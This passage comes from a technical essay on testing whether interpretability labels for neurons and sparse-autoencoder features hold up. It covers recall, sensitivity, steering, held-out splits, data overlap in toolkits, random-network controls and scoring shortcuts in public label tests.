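| Hebrew script | 0.55 |
| Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits | 0.38 |

Bricken and colleagues attribute the low value for base64 mostly to an overly broad rule. The rule also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature. "Base64" could equally be the right label and the rule a bad definition of it. A researcher can't measure recall without deciding exactly which inputs the label covers.

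Recall is harder to measure for abstract concepts. Templeton and colleagues report difficulty measuring it rigorously, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias, and a feature may stand for something more specific than its label. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one feature on its most central topic.

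Tian, Tian and Hu (*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025) found a way to test thousands of features by leaving out the label. They define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on text similar to its activating examples. For each feature, they collected the ten strongest examples and five more sampled with a preference for strong activations. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these 15 examples, and the feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it.

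The researchers took 10,000 of the roughly one million features in an autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B and first removed those that the method could not test fairly. They kept a feature only if it had at least 15 activating examples in two million tokens and stayed active on at least 90 per cent of its examples after they had cut each one to about 20 tokens. This left 2,061 features.

Most features did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Across all the features, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24. A high label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature will respond to another example of the same kind.

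Tian and colleagues tested whether generated texts had failed to activate features because the language model wrote unsuitable texts. They showed people a feature's activating examples beside one further text, without saying where the text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature, the judges rated 79 per cent indistinguishable from the examples and only one unrelated. They also rated 83 per cent of the texts that had activated the feature indistinguishable from the examples.

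Each feature's figure is rough because it is based on only ten texts. A feature that responds to 70 per cent of suitable texts has a 15 per cent chance of responding to five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may respond more often than their figures suggest. The same feature would respond to two or fewer only about once in 600 tries, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

Sensitivity is also more lenient than a label's recall, because any activation above zero counts as a success and the new texts imitate mostly strong examples. When Tian and colleagues added an automatically written label to the prompt, fewer of the new texts activated the feature. After looking at samples, they suspected that labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. If so, a feature responds to a smaller share of texts that fit its label than of texts that resemble its examples.

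A feature can have poor sensitivity even when the network has detected the concept. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a feature for algebra is active instead, an effect called feature absorption. Training encourages this because the penalty on active features is smaller for one than for two. Absorption may also help explain why average sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. A narrower feature can have a more precise label but miss more cases of a concept, so a group of features may detect the concept better than any one of them.

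Huang and colleagues started from the label, constructing sentences that did or did not refer to the concept in GPT-4's label for a neuron and checking which ones activated the neuron. The high error rates described earlier are evidence against the labels but don't show why the labels fail. Tian and colleagues point out that a test built from a label always measures the label and the unit together. This matters less for a neuron, because the neuron is part of the network and any mismatch is a fault in the label. But a sparse-autoencoder feature is itself an approximation, so the fault could be in either the label or the feature.

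### The case for reading only strong activations

Researchers who rely on top examples can answer that weak activations hardly matter, because a large activation usually affects the network more than a small one. If the label is right where the unit has most of its influence, its mistakes on weak activations make little difference.

Bricken and colleagues make this argument for their Arabic feature. Their model suits it well because it has only one layer, so a feature's effect on the scores for possible next tokens is nearly proportional to its activation. Removing the feature worsened predictions of Arabic text both where it was strongly active and where it was about half as active, with a larger effect where it was stronger. When they weighted activations by size, most of the total came from Arabic script. The share of Arabic rises with activation, so the weighted share must be higher than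 the 81 per cent found by counting tokens.

This is a good defence of the label "Arabic script". It is a weaker defence of reading only the top ten examples, because "strong activations" can cover thousands of tokens. In the invented unit with an exponential distribution, the strongest fraction *q* of activations accounts for a share

$$q\,(1 - \ln q)$$

of the total activation.

| Activations | Number of tokens | Share of total activation |
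|---|---|---|
| Top ten | 10 | 0.4% |
| Top 1% | 200 | 6% |
| Top 10% | 2,000 | 33% |
| Top 25% | 5,000 | 60% |
| Top 50% | 10,000 | 85% |

Here a researcher could ignore the weaker half of the activations and lose only 15 per cent of the total activation. But the ten examples behind a typical label account for less than 0.5 per cent of it. Real units may have a larger share of the total in their strongest activations, as in the earlier example where legal citations made up 3 per cent of the activations and 38 per cent of the total. The argument from influence therefore justifies reading well down the ranking, until the activations add up to the share of the total that the researcher wants to explain.

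Oikarinen and Weng report that, in image networks, the highest activation range accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. They also found that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from the top examples and can't be reliably predicted from them. This is direct evidence against the defence, at least for neurons. The evidence may apply less to sparse-autoencoder features, which are inactive on most inputs and so have fewer weak activations whose effects could add up.

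Proportionality is also less certain in models with more layers. For these, Bricken and colleagues have only conjectures and rules of thumb, except that a very small activation must have a small effect. Even when a unit's effect on a token's score is exactly proportional to its activation, its effect on the token's probability is not. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens. If their scores are equal, adding 0.5 to one raises its probability from 50 to 62 per cent. If one is already 5 points ahead, adding 3 to its score raises its probability only from 99.3 to nearly 100 per cent. A weak activation can therefore change the output more when the scores are close than a strong one does when one token is far ahead.

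For some purposes, a user can avoid the problem by putting the threshold in the label. "Arabic script, when the activation is above 5" is 98 per cent precise, which may be enough for an alarm that goes off only at high activations. Templeton and colleagues also point to the greater influence of strong activations, and call the good match at high levels encouraging. For a label without a threshold, that match is only part of the evidence needed.

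### Labels from a unit's effect on the output

If the argument for top examples depends on what a unit does to the output, researchers could base the label on that effect. This is straightforward in a one-layer model, where multiplying a feature's direction by the model's output weights gives the amount by which the feature raises or lowers the score of each token in the vocabulary. The Arabic feature most raises the scores of Arabic characters and pieces of them.

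The label suggested by a feature's strongest activations sometimes differs from the one suggested by its effect on the output. One feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* activates most strongly on the word "the" in mathematical prose, so its top examples suggest the label "the, in mathematics". Its main effect is to make words such as "denominator" more likely, which suggests a label such as "a mathematical noun phrase comes next". The feature also activates on words such as "special" and "this", which fit only the second label, because a noun phrase can follow them too.

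Bricken and colleagues also used the output weights to test labels that Claude had written from activations alone. Claude was given a label and a token and had to predict whether the feature should make that token more likely. Half of the tokens were among those that the feature raised most, and half were random, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons. It would get the same scores by answering about 48 per cent of the questions correctly for features, and 16 per cent for neurons, and guessing the rest. Labels written from activations therefore predict some of a feature's effect, but much of it remains unpredicted.

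In deeper networks, later layers transform a unit's contribution before it reaches the output, so reading the weights directly is less reliable. Researchers can instead use steering, which means artificially raising or lowering the activation, and see how the output changes. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) applies steering to image models, where the existing method shows a labelling model the images that activate a feature most.

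Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared labels derived from a feature's inputs with labels derived from its outputs. The output-based labels better captured the feature's causal effect, and combining the two sources gave the best results on both kinds of test. Feldhus and Kopf list this paper among studies that evaluate labels both by the inputs that activate a unit and by intervention. The benefit of combining sources fits the mathematical example, in which neither the word "the" nor the nouns that follow it would be a complete description.

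### When an intervention is independent evidence

Templeton and colleagues also tested their labels by steering. When they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal activation, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. When they held the transit feature at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The researchers stress that they had interpreted the features only from contexts that activated them, and then intervened in contexts that did not.

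By the standard of Kriegeskorte and colleagues, an intervention gives independent evidence for a label if choosing the label could not have biased the result in its favour under the null hypothesis. Here the null hypothesis is that the label's theme has nothing to do with the unit's effect on the output. If ten top passages mention bridges by coincidence, that will not make the model talk about bridges when someone raises the feature's activation on an unrelated prompt. An intervention on new prompts therefore meets the standard if the label came from activations alone.

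A test on outputs can easily lose that independence if a researcher removes the unit's contribution from the same passages that produced the label, because most of the tokens whose predictions could change are already on the label's theme. A unit that affects all predictions broadly would then seem to affect that theme specifically. Testing a label written from outputs on those same outputs is also circular, so such a label needs a test on new outputs or on inputs. The rubric in *Towards Monosemanticity* is circular in this way, because the annotator used the promoted tokens to form the interpretation and then gave points for their consistency with it.

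Testing on new prompts doesn't correct selective reporting either. If researchers steer a hundred features and publish the four most striking results, readers learn little about the other 96.

Even an independent intervention does not test every claim in a label. Steering a feature at ten times its maximum activation takes it even further from its ordinary behaviour than the top examples do. This can confirm that the feature's direction promotes talk of the bridge, but it gives no information about the tokens on which the feature is weakly active or the mentions of the bridge on which it is inactive. A feature with a precision of 3 per cent could therefore pass the steering test.

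Huang and colleagues show why it is useful to test separately what activates a unit and how the unit affects the model's output. They checked the neurons' activations on constructed sentences, then intervened on the neurons to see whether they carried the labelled concept through to the output, and found little or no such causal effect. The labels came from GPT-4's reading of activations, so the way they were chosen would not have made either test easier or harder to pass if there were no real effect. The corresponding experiment for weak activations would remove a unit's contribution from new text in which it is only slightly active, and measure whether the predictions that get worse are the ones its label implies.

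## Testing a label on examples that did not produce it

Steering shows how a unit affects the output. To test whether the unit activates where its label implies, researchers can run new text through the network and measure the unit's activations, much as neuroscientists test an effect on scans they have set aside. Most published labelling protocols use at least some new passages. They differ in which part of the activation range these passages come from and in how strictly researchers separate them from the passages used to produce the label.

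### What has to stay apart

A held-out test needs one set of texts for writing the label and another for scoring it. It also needs a new set for scoring after any choice that depends on earlier scores, such as which features to publish or which of several candidate labels to keep.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 labels on 20 new passages each, and every label has a long-run accuracy of 70 per cent. By luck, the ten best will score about 94 per cent on average, but they would fall back to about 70 per cent on another 20 passages. Each test is sound by itself because the labelling model never saw the passages, but reporting the scores used to choose the ten best labels overstates their accuracy. This is a real risk, since van der Ben and colleagues found that a new random draw of passages could leave almost no agreement about which ten features scored best. The researcher can avoid it by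 choosing the ten on one set of passages and reporting their scores on another, or by reporting a random sample of features.

The same applies to choosing between labels. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) scored 105 published labels for 49 GPT-2 features, most of which had two labels. Chen then repeatedly split each feature's test passages in half and checked whether both halves favoured the same label. The halves disagreed in 25 per cent of cases for one set of passages and 31 per cent for another, compared with the 52 per cent expected from guessing. The scores therefore give some information about which label is better, but a label often wins by chance. A researcher who rewords a label after reading its failures has used the test passages to produce it, and needs new passages for the next test.

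The choice of which features to test can change the average label score, even when that choice ignores the scores. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares labels for the 100 features whose removal most harmed a model's predictions with labels for 100 random active features, using the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. In GPT-2, labels for the important features averaged 0.47 and labels for the random ones 0.75. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.84 and 0.82. The study ranked the features on separate articles, so the ranking could not have distorted the test, and all four averages are fair estimates for their groups. In GPT-2, however, the average for the random features greatly overstates how well the labels work for the important ones.

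### How existing protocols choose their examples

OpenAI ran its 2023 simulation tests in two versions, one mixing the passages that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones and the other using only random passages. According to Chen's description of the released files, the first five passages for each neuron in the mixed version are the ones that activated it most strongly. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations for the 400 neurons in Chen's sample.

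A label that fits only a neuron's strongest activations can score well on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, yet predict almost nothing in a handful of random passages alone, where the neuron is usually inactive or weakly active. A large gap between the two scores therefore suggests that the label describes only the strongest activations.

Random passages work less well for sparse-autoencoder features, which are inactive on nearly all text. Five passages of 64 tokens contain 320 tokens. If a feature has a one-in-a-thousand chance of activating on each token, independently of the others, it will be inactive on all 320 about 73 per cent of the time. The correlation is then undefined because the feature's activation is constant. Researchers who want a score for every feature have to add passages on which they know the feature is active.

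A common protocol for features takes the 20 passages with the highest activation. A model writes the label from five of them, and the scorer then predicts activations on five others and on five random passages. An accidental pattern in the first five is unlikely to recur in the other five, so the protocol guards well against overfitting. It does little to prevent generalising from the strongest activations to the rest. If a feature activates in 20,000 passages, all ten strong passages come from the top 0.1 per cent. The earlier label "legal citations", which fitted only 3 per cent of a unit's activations, would pass this test easily.

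SAEBench, the public benchmark for autoencoders, scores detection on passages that it holds back from the labelling model. Chen rebuilt its test windows for 50 features and looked at 200 activating ones, or four per feature. Four is very few for judging one label, since a scorer that recognises 70 per cent of a feature's activating windows would recognise all four 24 per cent of the time, and two or fewer 35 per cent of the time. Much of this error cancels when SAEBench averages over many features to compare autoencoders, which is its purpose, but the error remains in the score of any single feature.

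Of these studies, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* separates its data most cleanly. It uses different Wikipedia articles for ranking the features, writing the labels and testing the labels, with about 500,000 tokens each for writing and testing. The tests use up to 50 activating examples, drawn from all four quarters of the nonzero activations, and 50 examples on which the feature does not activate. One language model writes the labels and another scores them, and then the two swap roles.

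The next table grades these protocols, and three discussed below, by the most demanding of the four kinds of test set out earlier.

| Protocol | Examples in the test | Most demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeSAE | The top examples behind the description | The label's own examples |
| OpenAI, mixed passages | Strong and random passages | New top examples, at best |
| Common feature protocol | Five other top passages and five random ones | New top examples |
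| SAEBench | Held-back windows, about four of them activating | New top examples, at least |
| OpenAI, random passages | Whatever the corpus contains | New examples from the whole range |
| delphi | 50 examples, ten of which the labelling model had seen | New examples, with an overlap |
| *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* | Examples from every quarter, in other articles | New examples from the whole range |
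| Image search | Pictures found by searching for the label | Another dataset, mainly for recall |

None of the text protocols includes a second dataset as standard. Articles from the same encyclopaedia share its style and subjects, so even the strictest split between articles used for labelling and articles used for testing could not have identified a unit like BERT's neuron 221, whose theme changed with the corpus.

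### An overlap in delphi

Sometimes software fails to keep test examples separate from labelling examples, even when researchers intend it to. Delphi is EleutherAI's public toolkit for labelling features and scoring the labels by detection or fuzzing. Chen ran its code for 50 features and found that, for each, 10 of the 50 test examples had also gone to the labelling model.

The random seed caused the overlap. A computer makes "random" choices by following a long fixed sequence of numbers, and the seed sets where in the sequence it starts. Delphi reset the seed to the same value before drawing examples for the label and again before drawing examples for the test, so the two draws were not independent. Shuffling the examples once and splitting them into two sets would have prevented the overlap.

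If ten of the 50 activating examples in a test were also used to produce the label, the effect on its score is probably small. A label that fits all ten and 70 per cent of the 40 new examples fits 38 of the 50, or 76 per cent, which raises balanced accuracy by 0.03. A label based on coincidence that fits all ten but only 5 per cent of the new examples would still fail, because it would fit only 12 of the 50.

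But researchers often care about differences of that size, such as the gain that Paulo and colleagues got from showing the labelling model more passages. The bias also may not cancel when researchers compare methods, because an overlap helps a method that follows its examples closely, including their accidental features, more than one that writes broader labels. Chen's finding comes from one version of the code and does not show which published scores the overlap affected. Anyone with the saved example lists can check by looking for passages that occur in both.

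### Describing and scoring from the same examples

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, used the same examples to label each feature and to score it. They proposed a sparse autoencoder that, for each token, learns from the network layer that matters most for predicting the next token. To show that its features are easier to interpret than those of other autoencoders, they sampled 100 features per method and sent each feature's top examples to GPT-4o. In a single reply, GPT-4o described the feature in a sentence, classified what triggered it, and gave a score from 1 to 5. A 5 meant a clear pattern with no exceptions, a 4 a clear pattern with one or two exceptions, and a 1 no pattern.

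The average score was 4.44 for the new autoencoder and between 4.15 and 4.25 for the other three reported. These scores measure how uniform a feature's top examples look to GPT-4o. They do not measure whether the description would predict the feature's activation on other text, because GPT-4o made no predictions.

When there are few examples, a pattern can also satisfy the rubric by coincidence. Features qualified for the sample with as few as four examples, so the two exceptions the rubric allows could be half of them. If the earlier reader checked four random sentences against a list of 50 patterns, each present in 5 per cent of sentences, at least two of the sentences would share a pattern about half the time. A sensible judge would not call that a clear pattern, but the rubric's wording does not rule it out. Many features had dozens of examples, so this may have affected few of the scores.

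Zeng and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human annotators, who rated 100 features with the same prompt and rubric. The scores were identical for 91 features, differed by one point for seven and by two points for two. This is good evidence that GPT-4o rates top examples much as people do, but not that either rating predicts activations. If ten passages share a theme by accident, a person and a language model can both describe that theme and give it a 5.

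Zeng and colleagues used the score to compare autoencoders and put every method through the same procedure, so the comparison supports the narrow claim that their autoencoder's features have more uniform top examples. That uniformity is a real property of a feature, and users may want it. But they also describe the features as "cleaner in semantic content", a claim that would need testing on weaker activations and new text.

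### Searching the web for the label

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested labels on inputs from a different source. They trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and studied the 64 neurons of one late layer. They ran the network on 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people had marked the objects in each picture. For each neuron, they compared the images that gave at least 80 per cent of its highest activation with those that gave at most 20 per cent. A logic program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for the one, or the pair, that best separated the two groups.

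Fifty of the neurons activated on at least some images, and each received a label that sorted more than 96 per cent of its images into the right group. This figure may overstate how well the labels fit, because if nearly all of a neuron's images belong to the low group, a label that applies to none of the images also sorts nearly all of them correctly. Some of the two million available categories will also fit by chance.

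Dalal and colleagues therefore treated the labels as hypotheses. They searched Google Images for each label, collected the first results (up to about 200 in most cases), and ran those images through the network. They called a label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its new images activated the neuron strongly, and only 20 of the 50 labels met that threshold.

| Neuron | Label | Original images sorted correctly | Its new images that activate the neuron | Other new images that activate it |
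|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk | 99.4% | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 0 | building, dome | 99.7% | 90.4% | 78.2% |
| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 99.9% | 0% | 1.2% |

The label for neuron 60 performed almost perfectly on the images that produced it, but none of the label's 87 new images activated the neuron. A researcher who had checked only the original images would have ranked this label above "cross_walk".

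A test also needs inputs that do not fit the label, as neurons 0 and 1 show. The rule for confirming a label considers only the images for that label, so it measures recall. By this rule, "building, dome", the program's second choice for neuron 0, passed with a slightly higher figure than "cross_walk" for neuron 1. But 78 per cent of the images for other labels also activated neuron 0. Suppose one picture in 50 shows a crosswalk and one in 50 a domed building. Activation of neuron 1 then raises the chance of a crosswalk from 2 to about 6 per cent, while activation of neuron 0 raises the chance of a domed building only to 2.3 per cent, which is almost no help in judging whether the label applies.

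Dalal and colleagues also guarded against bias from choosing which labels to report. They used 80 per cent of the new images to confirm labels and kept the rest for a final comparison. Across the 20 confirmed labels, an average of 92.8 per cent of the images used for confirmation activated the labelled neuron, compared with 93.4 per cent of the reserved images. Selecting the labels had therefore not noticeably inflated their scores, probably because most of the confirmation figures were based on at least 100 images. Nineteen of the 20 labels had significantly higher activations on their own reserved images than on other images. The exception was neuron 0's first label, "building". The difference for its second label, "building, dome", was significant but too small to be useful.

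The paper's activation threshold is inconsistent with its reported mean. It counts an image as activating neuron 1 only if the activation is at least 8.72, and reports that 43 of the 47 reserved crosswalk images qualified. The mean activation over all 47 would then be at least 8.0, but the paper gives 4.17. The counts probably include activations well below the stated threshold. If so, the contrast between the labels remains, but the percentages show how often the neurons activate at all rather than how often they activate strongly.

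Failures on search results are also harder to interpret than failures on new images of the kind that produced the label. A search engine does not always return what the label names. Most of the pictured crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, unlike the photographs in ADE20K, and another was mostly sky. Some of the 30 rejected labels may be right for photographs of scenes and fail only on other kinds of pictures. A researcher could find out by having people check the search results and testing the same labels on new photographs from ADE20K.

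### Features with too few examples

A held-out test needs examples of its own, and rare features have few. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses articles containing about 500,000 tokens for testing. A feature that activates on one token in a thousand would appear there about 500 times, but one that activates on one in 100,000 would appear only about five times. The study avoided the problem by keeping only features active on more than about 0.09 per cent of tokens, so its results do not cover rarer ones.

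Testing a label on few examples gives an imprecise estimate of its precision. If a label fits 40 of 50 activating examples, the 95 per cent interval for its precision runs from 67 to 89 per cent. If it fits 8 of 10, the interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent, so the label could be good or could be wrong half the time.

The obvious remedy is to run more text through the network, which usually takes modest compute because one pass records every feature at once. A researcher needs about 80 million tokens to find 80 activations of a feature that occurs once per million tokens. Scoring adds little compute, because the scorer reads only the selected passages.

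Cross-validation, which neuroscientists use when data are limited, helps less here because each round would produce a different label. The average score would show how well the procedure labels this feature, rather than how good any one label the researcher could publish is. For very rare features, it may be more honest to publish the label as untested.

### Copies on both sides of the split

Web text is full of repeated material such as licences, cookie notices and syndicated news. If 200 copies of one licence activate a feature, a random split puts about 100 on each side, so a label written from the licence will pass because it is tested on the same text.

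Overlapping passages cause the same problem within a document. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, each example is a token with up to 32 tokens before it, so two examples five tokens apart can share 28 of their 33 tokens. The study used each article either for writing labels or for testing them, so overlapping examples could not be split between the two.

Assigning whole documents to one side does not deal with copies of a text in different documents. When they trained classifiers on features in a separate experiment, the researchers also removed duplicate texts, including test texts that appeared in the training data. Exact matching like this misses copies with a changed name or date. To catch these, a researcher can group passages that share many short runs of words and put each group entirely on one side. The image search has a similar weakness, since the same stock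 photograph can appear on several websites and so be among both the confirming and the reserved images.

### How hard the silent examples are

Every detection test also needs passages that don't activate the feature, and the result depends heavily on where they come from. Suppose a feature responds to legal citations and its label is "formal English". If the non-activating passages are chosen at random, they might come from recipes, sports reports and forum posts, which a scorer can easily reject, so the label would score well. The label would fail if they came from contracts and court judgments, because those are also in formal English.

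*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measured the difference. Its harder test used passages on which the labelled feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for random features of ordinary autoencoders in eight language models.

| Label written by | Scored by | Random silent passages | Harder silent passages |
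|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The labels lost more than a quarter of their advantage over guessing when tested on harder passages. Many of them therefore identify the general area in which a feature is active but don't distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

Part of the drop may come from the feature rather than its label. When two features split a concept, as the Arabic features in *Towards Monosemanticity* do, a passage that activates only one may fit the other's label perfectly. A scorer that accepts the passage for the other feature is applying the label correctly, and the error comes from that feature's poor recall. The harder test mixes these errors with those caused by overly broad labels, and only reading the passages can separate them.

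Random silent passages show how often the label would apply to ordinary text when the feature is inactive, while harder ones show which other meanings the test has ruled out. A score is hard to interpret without a description of the silent passages, because the researcher can raise or lower it by changing them. How researchers prepare the passages can also let a scorer find the right answer without using the label.

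### A worked test for one feature

The following example applies these precautions to a single feature, using invented numbers. The feature activates in 3 per cent of the passages in a corpus. The researcher hopes to make the wide claim that the feature activates where the label applies and not elsewhere.

1. The researcher groups near-copies and divides the documents at random into three parts, for writing, choosing and final testing. All documents in a group go into the same part. Each part is large enough to contain several hundred activating passages from different documents.
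2. From the writing part, a language model reads ten top passages, five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, and 30 silent passages. It proposes "legal citations", "formal legal English" and "abbreviations followed by numbers".
3. The researcher compares the three labels on 50 activating and 50 silent passages from the choosing part. These include passages that separate the candidates, such as "fig. 12" and a contract without citations. The researcher may reword the labels and test again at this stage, and settles on "legal citations".
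4. Before opening the final part, the researcher writes down the label, the scorer, the activation that counts as active, and the results that would count as failure.
5. From the final part, the researcher draws 100 activating passages at random, 100 random silent ones, and 100 silent ones on which a similar feature is active. A model that did not write the label judges whether it fits each passage.
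6. The researcher uses a search rule to find 200 legal citations in the final part without looking at the activations, and then counts how many activate the feature.

| Final test | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages that fit the label (precision) | 82 of 100 | 73–88% |
| Random silent passages that fit it | 3 of 100 | 1–8% |
| Harder silent passages that fit it | 24 of 100 | 17–33% |
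| Legal citations that activate the feature (recall) | 90 of 200 | 38–52% |

With the random silent passages, balanced accuracy is about 0.90, which most papers would report as a success. The label fits about four in five activating passages, so it is a good guide to what the feature responds to. But the feature is silent on more than half of the legal citations, so the wide claim fails. The researcher can publish the claim that when the feature is active, it is usually on a legal citation, but that it misses more than half of legal citations.

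The other results already give an estimate of recall without the extra work of step 6, but it is imprecise. In 100,000 passages, 3,000 activate the feature and the label fits 82 per cent of them, or 2,460. It also fits 3 per cent of the 97,000 silent passages, or 2,910. Recall is then 2,460 out of 5,370, or 46 per cent, which is close to the direct count. But the 3 per cent figure is based on just three silent passages that fit the label, and the interval for that figure alone allows a recall anywhere from about 23 to 71 per cent.

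If the label had failed on the final part, the researcher could have written a better one, but would then have needed new documents for the final test. Before using the label on another kind of text, such as news reports, the researcher should repeat steps 5 and 6 on that text without changing the label.

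## Controls with random networks, shuffled labels and rules that ignore the label

A label can score well on held-out examples even if the network has learned nothing or the scorer does not use the label. Null tests check for this by running the whole procedure where there is nothing to find, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues did when they replaced brain scans with random numbers. To test labels this way, a researcher can randomise the network, the autoencoder or the pairing of labels with features.

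### Good scores from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of transformers (the type of network behind current language models), and trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each model.

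| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Random in the same way, but fixed for each token |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random in the same way | Trained |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector every time a token occurs |

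The researchers drew 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained network and the three randomised ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The paper charts these comparisons and also lists scores for a few randomly drawn features. Scores for the 16 features from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model average 0.85, and those for the first five from the noise control range from 0.46 to 0.57.

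In the noise control, tokens have no consistent embedding, so the features have no pattern for a label to describe, and the scores fall to chance. This shows that the procedure does not give every label a good score. The good scores for randomised networks must therefore reflect something real about their features.

The label scores of trained and randomised models overlapped less in the smallest models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. The gap narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues still found the overlap when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, so too little training does not explain it. They tested only one family of models and one labelling model.

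### What the random features respond to

Many features of the randomised networks respond to a single word. One in layer 12 was active on "small" in all three of its listed examples, and others were active on "papers" or "tasks". The labelling model described the "small" feature as adjectives of size, or nouns described in terms of their size. A scorer given that label can easily recognise new passages in which "small" is marked. The held-out score then fairly measures how well the label predicts when the feature is active, but the feature shows only that the network represents "small" differently from other tokens, which it can do without training.

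To measure how far each feature depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

$$H = -\sum_v q_v \log q_v$$

Here $q_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token *v*. The entropy is zero if the feature is active on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers.

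The relation between entropy and label score also differed between randomised and trained networks. In randomised networks, features that responded to more tokens tended to have lower-scoring labels. Trained networks had some features that responded to many tokens and still had good labels. One in layer 16 responded to numbers used as identifiers, such as house numbers and postcodes, and its label scored 0.96. This difference is not visible in an average label score. Entropy alone would not be enough to detect it either, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy, but its labels explained nothing.

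### Structure already in the text

One reply to this result is that the features of a random network may be real features of the text. Most words and topics are rare, so only a few of the many possible ones occur in any passage. Random weights can preserve this sparse structure. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where *z* is a long list with few large values, *D* compresses it into a shorter list, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

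$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same few entries of *z* are still large and only their directions have changed, so a sparse autoencoder may be able to find them again.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random two-layer networks. The data had 512 sparse components in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. Before the random network, autoencoders could represent these data with far fewer active features than they needed for Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. After the network, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that random networks can make noise look sparse. The researchers don't know how much of the transformer result comes from structure that the random network preserves and how much from structure it adds.

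They cite earlier work on board games, which found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way most words are. How well a randomised network scores may therefore depend on the data.

The reply is a good defence of the labels. If a feature responds to the word "small", a label that says so is right whether or not anyone trained the network. But the reply does not justify treating a high average score as evidence that an autoencoder has found concepts the network learned. Heap and colleagues criticise only that inference, and they accept that autoencoders may recover more from trained transformers than from random ones.

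### Random features in a trained network

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network unchanged and fixed either the autoencoder features' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which tests how well a few features predict a property of the text, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's behaviour. This extends the finding from BERT that random directions have themes about as often as neurons.

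Some measures pass this kind of control. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations, using the image model CLIP. The paper's own scores, which match features to annotated concepts, were much lower for both controls. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. Annotations may help because they fix the list of concepts in advance, whereas a labelling model can search for any phrase that fits.

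### Crops and marks that give away the answer

Even with a trained network and new passages, a test can contain clues to the answers. Chen looked for such clues in the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and labels, stores for GPT-2. Each test has 20 activating passages and five silent ones. The site cuts the activating passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91.3 per cent of the time. The middle token is therefore marked in nearly all activating passages and almost no silent ones.

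A rule that accepts a passage whenever its middle token is marked ignores both the label and the words. Over 500 random features, this rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels. Counting the marks works nearly as well as this rule, because silent passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating passages have 1.9. The counts differ because the software marks only the stronger activations in activating passages, but gives each silent passage as many marks as the activating passages have active tokens on average.

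The clue takes a different form in each set of tests.

| Tests | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Language-model scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | Accept if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
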